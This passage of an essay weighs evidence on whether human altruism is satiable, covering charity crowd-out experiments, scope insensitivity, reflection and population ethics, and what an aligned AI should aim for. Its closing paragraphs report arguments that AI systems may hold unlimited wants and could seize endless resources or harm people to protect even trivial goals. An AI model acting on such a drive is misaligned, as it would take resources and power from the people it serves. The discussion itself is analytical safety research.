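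| Donor | What they value about giving | Cut in gift if a stranger gives $1 | Cut in gift if a $1 tax goes to the charity | Gift from an income of $100,000 | Gift from an income of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave altruist | Logarithm of the total | 95 cents | $1 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Linear altruist | The total | Nothing | $1 | $10,000 | $910,000 |
| Warm-glow giver | Logarithm of their own gift | Nothing | 5 cents | $5,000 | $50,000 |

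The concave altruist gives these amounts only if nobody else gives. On an income of $100,000, they would stop giving once others had given about $5,300, which is far less than a large charity receives in a day. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) showed that if everyone gave for this reason, the share of people who donate would fall towards zero as the economy grew. Millions of ordinary people give to large charities, so most of them must have another motive.

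Linear altruism could also explain why the very rich keep giving. But linear altruists would give away everything above a fixed standard of living, and hardly any of them have done that so far.

### Books for a child

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give*, tested the model on 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh. They paired each student with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The American Red Cross would bring the child books, paid for by a foundation's fixed donation plus whatever the student added. Nobody else would give that child books, so the student controlled the total. Students divided $40 or $46 between themselves and the child in six situations, with the foundation giving between $4 and $34. The researchers carried out one of the six decisions, chosen at random. The average gift was about $21.

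Some situations imitated a tax by moving $6 from the student to the foundation. When this raised the foundation's donation from $4 to $10, students cut their gifts by 94 cents for each dollar moved, close to the full dollar that pure altruism predicts. When it raised the donation from $28 to $34, the cut was only 77 cents. Allowing for students who gave all or nothing changes these figures to 97 and 82 cents. Impure altruism predicts this decline, because another book matters less to a child who already has plenty, while the pleasure of giving one stays the same. The evidence for the decline is fairly weak, though (p = 0.07).

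Earlier experiments found anything from no crowd-out to complete crowd-out. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues think this may be partly because the experiments measured crowd-out at different levels of giving by others. A single measurement can also mislead, because someone who gives purely for the warm glow, but gives away 80 per cent of their money, will show 80 per cent crowd-out and look mostly altruistic.

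In the model that best fitted the students' choices, warm glow made up only about 3 per cent of the weight they put on giving. In separate analyses of each student, 37 behaved as pure altruists, 33 had mixed motives, 8 gave only for the warm glow, and 7 made choices too extreme to classify. But the model implies that once others had given a child more than about $62, only warm glow would lead a student with $40 to add anything.

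Other comparisons suggest that the students' altruism was concave. With their own budget still at $40, students cut their gifts by 64 cents for each extra dollar the foundation gave when its gift was small, and by 42 cents when it was large. Linear altruists would not have cut their gifts at all. But one child can enjoy only so many books, so even someone who cared equally about every child in the world would have given less as that child received more. An experiment testing whether altruism is linear in the number of people helped would have to vary how many children the foundation helps, rather than how much it gives to one.

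Some people give to a charity even when their gift doesn't increase what it receives. In a 2008 experiment, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman told participants that a charity would receive a fixed sum whatever they gave, because the experimenters would reduce their own contribution by the same amount. More than half gave anyway, and the average gift was about a fifth of their money. Pure altruism can't explain these gifts, though a few participants may have misunderstood the rules.

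### Donors outside the laboratory

In 2017, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers combined the results of many studies on whether government support crowds out private donations. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In data on real charities, it was associated with an increase of about 6 cents.

Real donors seldom know how much the government has given, so these data are weak evidence of their motives. Charities do know, and those that receive a grant put less effort into raising money. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that each dollar of grants reduced donations by about 75 cents, almost entirely because of this drop in fundraising.

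Matched donations are more informative because they change how much good each dollar does. In a study published in 2007, Dean Karlan and John List wrote to about 50,000 past supporters of an American non-profit and offered some of them a match. The offer raised donations by about a fifth, but adding $3 for every dollar worked no better than adding $1. The larger match doubles what a donor's dollar achieves, since the charity receives $4 instead of $2. The linear altruist in the table would halve their own spending to give more.

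Donors may have suspected that the charity would get the matching money whatever they did, in which case the match should not have affected them. But the result is also what we would expect if most people decide on a reasonable gift and give about that much, however much good it does.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Surveys can vary the size of a good much more than a charity can. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, economists argued over whether surveys could put a price on wildlife that most people will never see. Exxon paid for a test of the method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl were drowning. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds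 a year, another read 20,000, and a third read 200,000.

On average, people would pay $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three groups. This is an example of scope insensitivity.

A hundredfold rise in the amounts was unrealistic, because few people could afford to offer $8,000 for ducks. But someone who valued *N* birds in proportion to log₁₀(1 + *N*) should still have offered about 60 per cent more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. People's answers varied so widely that the survey could have missed a small rise, but it would probably have detected a rise of 60 per cent.

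Exxon had an obvious interest in discrediting such surveys, since the government could use them to claim damages. The economist Michael Hanemann also pointed out that the questionnaire described the deaths as much less than 1 per cent, less than 1 per cent, and about 2 per cent of the birds on the migration route. People who were thinking about the survival of the flock rather than each bird could reasonably have seen little difference between these figures.

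Other studies have found similar results, though. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) collected several of them in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*. The last column of the table gives each result as the percentage rise in payment each time the amount of good doubles. If people paid in proportion to the good done, this would be 100 per cent.

| Good | Increase in the good | Increase in what people would pay | Increase per doubling |
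|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfowl saved | 100-fold | 10% | 1% |
| Wilderness areas protected | 57-fold | 28% | 4% |
| Road injuries prevented | 3-fold | 29% | 17% |
| Risk removed from drinking water | 600-fold | 300% | 16% |

Payments respond more strongly to scale for the two goods that also protect the people paying. But even a weak response doesn't imply a ceiling. If payments rose by 16 per cent with every doubling in the size of the good, people would pay tens of thousands of times as much for a good 10²² times as large.

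### What people may be paying for

Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, suggested that people who answer such questions are buying moral satisfaction. They asked one group what they would pay for better disaster preparedness in general, and another what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and staff. The two groups named similar sums. If people are paying to feel that they have done their share, the smaller good works as well as the larger one. This is warm glow again, and it is satiable in the good done, because saving more birds for the same gift does not increase it.

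Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, compared what museum visitors would pay to address 37 public problems with how much satisfaction other visitors expected to get from contributing. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84. But the amounts were just as closely correlated with political support for each measure, which doesn't involve giving anything. So the amounts may simply reflect how strongly people feel about an issue.

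Kahneman and colleagues later explained the insensitivity without appealing to moral satisfaction. People who read about the ponds probably picture one exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. How bad they feel about that bird determines their answer, and the number of birds hardly affects it. On this account, the answers don't show how much people value 200,000 birds, because the people answering never tried to work that out.

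People also consider what share of a problem a measure would solve. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) found that people judged saving a fixed number of lives more beneficial when fewer people were at risk. In one version, clean water would save 4,500 refugees in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000.

In another of their studies, people said how many lives a treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 if it threatened 290,000. The second answer would also have been 9,000 if people had considered only the number of lives saved, and 174,000 if they had considered only the share of threatened people saved, so they seem to have considered both.

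A preference for solving a large share of a problem can be fully satisfied, because the share cannot exceed 100%. Someone with this preference would be just as satisfied by curing every patient in a small world as by curing every patient in a large one.

### One amount or several

Many economists replied that poorly designed surveys were to blame. Richard Carson reviewed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good. He reported in 1997 that in the great majority of these studies, groups asked about a larger amount were willing to pay significantly more.

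This is a good defence of surveys, but it doesn't show that preferences are linear. A survey passes this test if people would pay noticeably more for a larger good, even if they would pay only a little more for one a hundred times as large. The drinking-water study in the table passes easily.

Some of the successes are also open to question. Carson and colleagues asked Californians about pollution harming wildlife near Los Angeles. People would pay more to help two species of fish and two of birds than to help the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues objected that the birds were the bald eagle and the peregrine falcon, while the fish were the white croaker and the kelp bass. People may have offered more because they cared more about those birds, rather than because more animals would be helped.

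Amounts matter more when people can compare them. Few people know whether 20,000 is a large number of dead ducks, but anyone who sees it next to 2,000 knows that it is ten times as many. Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird study by Desvousges and colleagues, argues in a foreword to its 2010 edition that valuing a single amount is harder than shopping, because shoppers can see the alternatives. He cites a study in which people who chose between several options were more sensitive to scope than people who valued one option alone.

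Comparing a smaller good with a larger one doesn't always make people more sensitive to scale. *Testing for Robustness of Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Willingness to Pay Estimates*, a dissertation on endangered wildlife, reports that when separate groups each valued one set of species, the group valuing the larger set would pay significantly more. People who valued both sets would not pay significantly more for the larger one.

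Comparison can also reverse people's priorities. When Kahneman and colleagues asked about one problem at a time, people rated damage to coral reefs as more important than a rise in a blood cancer among the elderly. People who rated the cancer after the reefs gave it a much higher score than people who rated it first, and they rated it above the reefs. People probably judged each problem against others of its kind until they saw the two together and noticed that the cancer was killing human beings.

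Even when people notice amounts, they don't seem to multiply by them. Kahneman and Ritov told people that various animal populations had fallen by different percentages, and asked how much of a $40 donation they would redirect to each species. A steeper fall raised gifts by about the same amount for every species. If people were multiplying, someone who cared three times as much about dolphins as about another animal would have raised their gift three times as much for dolphins. People seem instead to have added a similar amount for a steeper loss, however much they cared about the species.

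### A mistake or a real preference?

If scope insensitivity is a mistake, these answers are poor evidence that altruism is satiable. The best reason to think it is a mistake is that people make the same one about matters of fact. They trust a striking result from a small sample more than a weaker result from a large one, even when the latter is better evidence. When they look back on a painful medical procedure, they largely ignore how long it lasted. We wouldn't conclude from this that people see no value in larger samples or shorter pain.

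The answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Someone who would pay $100 to protect one wilderness area and $128 to protect all 57 is offering 50 cents for each of the other 56. Yet they would probably have offered about $100 for any one of those if the survey had asked about it first. If people gave these answers because they just wanted some protected wilderness and didn't mind where, reminding them of similar goods they already have should change their answers, but Kahneman and colleagues note that it barely does.

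Many people also regret their own insensitivity when the victims are human. *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* (Slovic, 2006) observes that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often feel little for that person when he or she is one of many. Few readers would say that the hundred-thousandth victim of a massacre matters less than the first. *Psychic numbing and mass atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) concludes that feelings are not enough, and that governments should commit in advance to laws and institutions based on careful moral reasoning.

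Dollar amounts are an awkward measure of how much people care, because larger gifts require greater sacrifices. A commenter on *Scope insensitivity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that giving $100 means missing a night out, while $100,000 would be a large part of their savings. Someone might care a hundred times as much about a larger disaster and still not offer a hundred times as much money. This can't explain why offers rose only from $80 to $88, but it limits what any survey about payments can show.

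Gambles with lives avoid this problem. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 but would otherwise save nobody. Someone who valued lives linearly would be indifferent, but 72 per cent chose the certain option, as if each further life saved mattered less. A second group was given the same options described as 400 certain deaths, or a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78 per cent chose the gamble, as if each further life saved mattered more. So at least some of the apparent concavity comes from the wording.

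Even if people made no mistakes, their preferences might not be linear. Insensitivity to scale seems most likely to be a mistake when each victim matters for their own sake, as people do. It is easier to defend for ducks or wilderness, where people may mainly want the species to survive or some wild places to remain. We would need separate evidence to know whether people would change their answers after thinking the question over.

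Nearly all these studies are also about preventing deaths, injuries and damage. A person could come to care about every death equally without thinking that more happy lives would be better. Their altruism would be linear in the number of victims, but a world without victims would satisfy it completely, however large that world was.

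## Would reflection make people want more?

Someone who would pay about $80 to save either 2,000 birds or 200,000 might answer differently after a week's thought. A person's idealized preferences are what they would want after more information, reasoning and reflection. For example, a diner with a nut allergy may want the satay, but wouldn't if they knew the sauce contained nuts, and a good waiter would warn them.

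Some proposals for AI alignment would have AI systems behave like that waiter. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Roughly, an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act on those wishes where they agree. According to *CEV*, an essay by a utilitarian critic, Yudkowsky has since called his 2004 paper obsolete, but people still use the idea to describe what a very powerful AI should ultimately aim for.

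People's present wants are a poor target for an aligned AI because they rest partly on mistakes and contradict each other. In one experiment Americans thought it good to add a happy person to a world of ten billion, and in another they preferred a civilisation of one billion to one of ten billion. Earlier generations sincerely wanted things that few of their descendants would defend, such as slavery. But nobody can observe the idealized preferences people would have after reflection, so anyone who appeals to them has to predict how people would change their minds. If reflection made people want ever larger futures, the modest fortunes and small families they ask for today would be a poor guide to what the AI should do.

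### When selfish wants run out

Suppose a civilisation gives everyone all the comfort, health and free time they can use, and this takes a tiny fraction of its resources. The rest can only go towards what people want for others or for the world as a whole. Fulfilling those wishes could take all the remaining resources, so even people who are mostly selfish today would end up wanting most of the universe to go to other minds.

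A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an online post about what AI should aim for, relies on a similar idea. The commenter writes that people's "amoral" preferences tend to concern how their own lives go, not how matter is distributed across the universe. With so many resources available, people with conflicting selfish wants could therefore mostly each live as they liked.

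This argument depends less on reflection than it seems to, because someone with quasilinear preferences turns to moral goods as they get richer, even if they never reconsider anything. Reflection might change whether their wishes for others also level off, as they do for someone who only wants to end poverty and illness.

The argument also assumes that selfish wants stay satiable. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that people could develop new selfish wants whose satisfaction grows nearly linearly with resources. For example, someone able to redesign their own mind might come to want as many copies of themselves as possible, which no amount of matter would satisfy.

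Long traditions of reflection on selfish wants have mostly taught people to want less, though. Epicurus taught that the desires worth having are easy to satisfy, and Buddhists regard craving as a cause of suffering. These teachings were partly advice for people who couldn't have much more, so they are weak evidence about people who could have a galaxy. Still, hardly anyone has concluded after careful thought that they should want more for themselves without limit.

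### Has wealth made people more altruistic?

If selfish wants run out, we would expect people to become more altruistic as they get richer. Barnett (2023), in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, argues that this hasn't happened. People today are many times richer than their ancestors but still spend their money mainly on themselves, their families and friends. Gifts and charity made up only 3.1 per cent of the typical American household's spending in 2019.

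Barnett expects that aligned AI would mostly act like a great increase in wealth, and that people would use it the way they use wealth. They would settle other star systems for a return on their investment, not from a duty to fill the universe with happy beings. When they added to the population, they would usually do so because they wanted a family.

Other figures support this. Charitable giving in the United States has stayed close to 2 per cent of national income for about fifty years, although income per person has more than doubled. On the other hand, governments in rich countries now spend about a fifth of national income on pensions, health care and other social programmes, up from very little in 1900. Voters support much of this spending, but a lot of it is insurance they expect to use themselves.

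But income growth so far may be too small to test the argument. Suppose someone on $50,000 a year values a dollar spent on themselves a million times as much as a dollar spent on strangers, and the value they place on helping strangers is linear. If η for their own consumption is 1.5, they would value the two dollars equally once they consumed 10,000 times as much, or $500 million a year. They would spend everything up to that amount on themselves and give away the rest. Incomes in rich countries have risen perhaps ten- to twentyfold since 1800, which is too little to reveal such a preference.

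A few people can already afford to consume $500 million a year, and most of them keep their money. This supports Barnett better than the history of ordinary incomes does, although some billionaires hold shares to control their companies.

Barnett is also predicting what people will do, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Most people eat meat, for example, though Barnett notes that many of them privately admit they dislike making animals suffer. An AI that followed their purchases would keep the farms running. If knowing what happens on the farms would change what these people want, an AI that followed their idealized preferences might close them.

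### Asking people to think harder

In two of their population experiments, Caviola and colleagues tested whether thinking harder changes people's judgements. They told some respondents to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction. They told others to "think long and hard" and not to follow their gut reaction blindly, noting that they might agree or disagree with it after further reflection.

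In Study 3c, 461 respondents compared a civilisation of 1,000 people with much larger ones whose members were less happy or, for half of the respondents, less unhappy. In Study 3d, 482 respondents compared a population of 1,000 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 whose lives were less extreme. The table gives the average ratings for happy lives. A rating of 1 means the population of 1,000 is clearly better, 4 means both options are equally good, and 7 means the larger population is clearly better. Happiness runs from −100 to +100.

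| Alternative to 1,000 people at +100 | Told to answer quickly | Told to think hard |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at +90 | 4.17 | 4.48 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at +50 | 3.11 | 3.86 |
| The same 1,000, plus 1,000 at +10 | 2.71 | 3.39 |

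People told to think hard gave higher ratings to the larger population every time, so their judgements were closer to totalism. Caviola and colleagues had predicted this, because anyone can see at a glance that +100 is higher than +50, but comparing totals takes multiplication.

The effect was small, and in each study the instructions explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The reflective group in Study 3c still preferred a thousand people at +100 to a billion at +50, although the billion have 500,000 times as much total happiness. The rise in the average from 2.91 to 3.55 also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved slightly, or about one person in ten may have switched from one end of the scale to the other.

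Reflection did little to make people care more about the number of happy lives. Increasing a population at +50 from 100,000 people to a billion raised ratings hardly more in the reflective group than in the quick one. If reflection had turned people into totalists, the gap between the groups should have widened sharply as the population grew. Population size mattered more when the lives were miserable, and the same increase then moved ratings towards totalism by 0.68 points in the quick group and 1.03 in the reflective group. So reflection may strengthen the wish to avoid large amounts of suffering more than the wish for large amounts of happiness.

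Some of the effect may not come from reflection. Neither study included a group without instructions, so hurrying may have pushed the quick group away from totalism while the reflective group answered normally. People told to distrust their instincts may also choose more cautious answers, and in most rows of the table the reflective average is closer to 4. Caution can't explain why the reflective group favoured the larger population more strongly in cases where the quick group already favoured it, but each of those differences is small enough to be due to chance.

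In Study 3c, Caviola and colleagues' separate averages for men and women show only women becoming more totalist when told to reflect, but this difference deserves little weight because the reported figures probably contain an error. The quick group averaged about 3.5 across all the questions, while the women in it averaged 3.52 and the men 4.23, which is possible only if almost everyone in the group was a woman.

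The unhappy half of Study 3d gives the best reason to doubt that these instructions produced much reflection. Even people told to think hard leaned towards the world with an extra thousand people at −90, a choice few would defend after discussing it for an evening. A few sentences of instructions can show which way people's answers move when they slow down, but not where those answers would settle.

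### People who have thought for longer

Moral arguments can change what people want, at least when the arguments concern victims who already exist. In an experiment published in 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned more than a thousand university students to read about either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, and to discuss it for an hour. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the students who had discussed meat thought it was wrong to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29 per cent of the others. Their purchases of meat on campus also fell.

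More thought doesn't always lead people to do more. In a study published in 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic told people that a single named victim tends to attract more sympathy than a large number of anonymous ones. People's giving then became more consistent, but because gifts to a named girl fell by about half. Gifts to the millions described in statistics hardly changed.

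Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on tests of careful thinking were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad, which fits the direction of the results in Studies 3c and 3d. But these people may differ from others in many other ways.

Professional philosophers, who have thought about these questions longest, don't simply want more people. Caviola and colleagues write that moral philosophers tend to reject averagism, which is consistent with the effect of reflection in the experiments. But philosophers are more drawn to neutrality about creating happy people than the public was in those experiments, so on that point their intuitions favour larger populations less.

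Specialists seem to have become more willing to tolerate totalism's worst consequence, the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, more than two dozen philosophers and economists signed a joint article arguing that this consequence alone shouldn't rule out a theory of population ethics, because every theory has some implication that seems terrible. The article didn't endorse totalism, which some of its signatories rejected.

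Philosophers are divided on whether they would want to live forever. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 45 per cent said they would choose immortality or leaned towards it, and about 41 per cent said they would not. That suggests a much stronger desire for long life than Hornsey and colleagues found in their surveys, where the median ideal was 120 years, though those surveys asked about an ideal lifespan rather than immortality.

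Philosophers' opinions are limited evidence of what everyone would think after reflection. People who already care about future generations are more likely to study population ethics, and those who think the subject is silly don't write about it. Colleagues, teachers and the wish to publish something surprising also shape what philosophers believe.

### Where an argument can lead

An argument by the philosopher John Broome shows why reflection could take people in different directions. Suppose someone thinks that creating happy people makes the world neither better nor worse. They compare three worlds that are identical except that Ann doesn't exist in the first, has a decent life in the second, and has a wonderful life in the third. If creating Ann is neutral, each world with her is exactly as good as the world without her, so the two worlds with her must be equally good. But the wonderful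 life is better for Ann than the decent one, and nobody else is worse off.

The person has to revise at least one of these beliefs. They might decide that happy lives add value after all, which is a step towards totalism. Or they might decide that a world with Ann is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world without her. Someone who takes this second view has no reason to prefer a universe full of happy people to a solar system full of them, and they have reached it through careful thought rather than by overlooking the difference in numbers.

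People who agree that more happy lives are better can still conclude that the number of lives isn't what matters. *The Saturation View*, from Forethought, starts by observing that many theories imply that we should fill the universe with replicas of a small number of beings, because those beings turn resources into value most efficiently. Many people find this prospect empty. If they decide that variety is what they value, further copies will soon add little value, but they may still want vast resources if there are enough different kinds of life worth creating.

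Reflection could also lead people to want limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalist views on which the best outcome might be to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. Someone who came to hold such a view would think that each further galaxy people settled made things worse, whereas a satiated person would simply have no use for more galaxies.

### More than one answer

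In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no single answer to what a person would want on reflection. A person could reflect alone or with others, read novels or proofs, and meet the same arguments in a different order. They could reflect for a year or a million years, with their present brain or a much larger one. These procedures may lead to different values, and if nothing outside the person's own attitudes determines which procedure is right, the person has to choose between them. Someone undecided about totalism could then become a totalist by one reasonable procedure and an averagist or an environmentalist by another.

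In the discussion of *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, one participant calls it "literally false" that all human values would settle in the same place. Another replies that a Catholic and a utilitarian might eventually agree, because Catholicism is false and so wouldn't survive reflection. That reply works for values that depend on a factual belief, but it is harder to see what fact could show someone that ten billion happy people are better than one billion.

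*Convergence and Compromise*, also from Forethought, suggests that people with similar moral views today may not have reflected enough to drift apart. Two people who start in the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. If each step were random, a hundred times as many steps would leave them about ten times as far apart.

People also agree today because goods such as health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Advanced technology could give them much more specific things. One person might design lives of pure bliss and another lives full of achievement, and each might think the other was wasting galaxies.

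Superintelligent advisers would correct mistakes of fact and logic, and the essay describes a scenario in which each person runs billions of simulated reflections, some lasting millions of years. People who started from different intuitions, or trusted different ways of reflecting, could still reach different conclusions without anyone making an error. Some would not want to act on their conclusions. Forethought's shorter piece on morally motivated actors adds that people might avoid reflection that threatened their identity or interests.

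### Would easygoing views survive?

In *No Easy Eutopia*, for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill think there is little reason to expect people's moral views to become more easygoing, even after much more reflection. This is a stronger claim than that reflection is unpredictable. They base it on the essay's survey of possible views, in which most of the plausible ones are fussy.

Combined with the random walk, this is a fairly good argument that reflection would move people away from easygoing views. Most people's intuitions about common-sense utopia are easygoing now. If easygoing views are a small part of the range of possible views, people whose views drift at random will probably leave that part and are unlikely to return.

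But the survey covers mathematical forms of value, not the people who might hold them. Someone could accept that the main easygoing view gives absurd results when vast amounts of happiness and misery cancel out, but still hold it because they expect never to face such a case and find the alternatives worse. Philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion do much the same.

The survey also leaves out views on which some pairs of prospects can't be ranked. That is a reasonable simplification for an essay about quantities of value, but it excludes people who respond to Broome's argument by refusing to rank worlds with different populations. They can't assign common-sense utopia a number on the scale from extinction to the best feasible future, so they are neither easygoing nor fussy in the essay's sense. In practice they may be content with a future of almost any size, as long as the people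 in it live well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a psychological reason for their conclusion. People often believe their lives would be nearly perfect if they had some particular thing, then get it and see how much else could be better. The inhabitants of a common-sense utopia might likewise stop seeing it as close to the best possible. Easterlin found a similar pattern with swimming pools and holiday homes, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who says today that a certain future would be enough.

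This is a weaker reason to expect people to want a larger population. A family without a pool can see the neighbours' pool, but a happy society of a hundred billion would not notice the absence of people who had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that most people today do not find it at all intuitive that a larger society would be better, other things being equal. They also point out that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with much less than they could have had. Moorhouse and MacAskill regard that as a possible tragedy, but people who chose it after long reflection might disagree.

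## Do preferences measured at everyday scales hold at cosmic scales?

Economists have measured how the value of money changes across incomes that differ by a factor of perhaps a few thousand. The part of the universe that humanity could affect holds about 10²² stars. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts the number between 10²¹ and 10²³, and *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹. Predicting what people would want at that scale requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

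### Extending the curve

Take the standard formula for the value of consumption, set the value of today's consumption at 0, and choose units that give the curve a slope of 1 at that point. Consuming *c* times as much as today is then worth

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1−η)

or the natural logarithm of *c* if η is 1. The table compares the gain from doubling consumption with the gain from multiplying it by 10²². The last column gives the resources that would be enough for half of the larger gain.

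| η | Gain from doubling | Gain from multiplying by 10²² | Resources needed for half the larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 10²² | half of everything |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1,575 | 0.1% of everything |
| 1 | 0.69 | 51 | one part in 10¹¹ |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 9.9 | about 1,000 times today's level |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 2 | 4 times today's level |

A study that measured the value of a doubling to within 5 per cent could not reliably tell an η of 0.9 from an η of 1.1, but the gain from a 10²²-fold increase in resources is about 160 times as large at 0.9 as at 1.1. Uncertainty about the number of stars matters far less. With ten times as many stars, the logarithmic gain would rise from 51 to 53, and the gain at η = 1.5 would still be 2.

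The formula is an assumption, and the same choice can fit both a formula that puts a low ceiling on the value of money and one that puts no ceiling on it. Rabin cites an example that Bengt Hansson published in 1988, in which someone is indifferent between $7 for certain and an even chance of $21. If their attitude to a gamble is the same however rich they are, they will prefer the $7 to any gamble with less than about a 40 per cent chance of winning, whatever the prize. If the value of winnings is instead proportional to their amount raised to the power 0.63, $21 is worth twice as much as $7, which also fits the original choice. The person would then give up the $7 for a 1 per cent chance of about $10,400.

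Jones fits every version of the AI model to the same value for a year of life today. *The AI Dilemma*, a post that extends the model, calculates the ceilings on utility. By those ceilings, the average American is already 86 per cent of the way from death to infinite wealth if η is 2, and 92 per cent if η is 3. The logarithmic curve has no ceiling, even though it is fitted to the same value.

There is also a physical reason to doubt that a curve for personal consumption applies to galaxies. Ord calculates that even something travelling at the speed of light could go only half as far from Earth if it had to return. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so seven-eighths of the galaxies we could reach could never send anything back. For the most part, then, people can want those galaxies only for what happens there. Estimates of η come mainly from how people value their own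 consumption, so they are very weak evidence about such preferences.

### A growing number of satiable people

Even if each person's wants have a low ceiling, the best total for a whole population may have none. If value adds across people, resources *R* shared equally among *N* people are worth

N · u(R/N)

The zero point of *u* now matters. In the table, *u* was zero at today's consumption, which was fine because only differences in *u* counted. Here *u* must be zero for a neutral life, one that makes the world neither better nor worse. If we kept the table's zero point, a new person with an average American income would appear to add nothing.

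Jones's curve for η = 2 is u = 7 − 1/c, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of the American average of $40,000 and death has a value of 0. If a neutral life is no better than being dead, the neutral level is a seventh of that average, about $5,700 a year. More than half the world's people live on less, and few of them would agree that their lives are not worth living, so the curve seems to fail at low incomes as well. But it is useful for illustrating the argument.

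With this curve, the total is 7N − N²/R. If *N* is fixed, the total can never exceed 7N. If *N* can grow, the total is highest when N = 3.5R. Everyone then consumes about $11,400 a year and the total is 12.25R, so doubling the resources doubles the highest possible total.

If 100 billion people each consumed 100 times the American average, each would have a value of 6.99, almost at the ceiling, and doubling their resources would raise the total value by only 0.07 per cent. The original resources could instead support 35 trillion people on $11,400 a year, which would make the total value 175 times as high.

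Other curves give the same result, as long as a life needs some minimum of resources to be worth living. If each person gets *x*, resources *R* can support R/x people, and their total utility is R · u(x)/x. The *x* that maximizes this total doesn't depend on *R*, so the maximum is proportional to *R*. A critical level raises the best *x*, but the maximum is still proportional to *R*.

This works only for someone who adds value across people and thinks new people count, and many of Caviola and colleagues' respondents did not seem to do this. If only the people now alive matter, *N* is fixed and the ceiling remains.

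*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that the argument can apply to averagists too, depending on who else exists. In their example, ten billion people have a well-being of 1. An averagist would rather raise them all to 2 than create any number of new people at 1.5. Now suppose there are also 10²⁰ beings, such as animals or distant aliens, whose average well-being is 0 and whom the choice doesn't affect. Creating seven billion people at 1.5 would then raise the average more than doubling the well-being of the original ten billion would.

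The reason is that *n* new people raise the average of a background population of *Z* in proportion to n / (n + Z). This has the same form as the ceiling formula in the opening section and is nearly linear while *n* is much smaller than *Z*. With a background of 10²⁰ and a hundred billion people around each star, half the possible gain would come from the first billion stars. Few people who favor a high average mean to include insects, and an averagist who counted only humans would reach the halfway point much sooner.

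### One want without a limit

One person can also have both satiable and insatiable wants. Suppose that all of someone's satiable wants together are worth at most 1, and that they also value each star system full of happy people at 10⁻⁹, without limit. With one such system, the second want is worth only 10⁻⁹, which no survey could detect. With a billion, far fewer than the number of star systems in the Milky Way, it is worth as much as all their other wants combined could be. With 10²², it is worth 10¹³.

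On the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares argue that complicated preferences, in both people and AI systems, are likely to include at least one want like this. For example, if someone has 100 wants and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of being unlimited, the chance that at least one is unlimited is 87 per cent.

That calculation assumes the chances are independent, which may be wrong. If people value things through feelings, and there is a limit to how strongly a brain can feel, then all their wants may level off for the same reason. In that case, having more wants would not make it more likely that one of them is unlimited.

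Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a satiable goal can use up endless resources. An AI that only wanted to paint a car red could keep checking that it was red, or build defences in case anybody tried to repaint it. People might likewise want to protect a common-sense utopia against aliens who could arrive in millions of years. But these wants differ from the linear one in how much the extra resources are worth. If a utopia is already 99.9 per cent certain to survive, perfect protection adds at most a thousandth of its value. Someone might put every spare star into defences, but they would lose very little by going without them. This difference matters less to Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, since an AI that cared nothing for people could harm them for a tiny gain.

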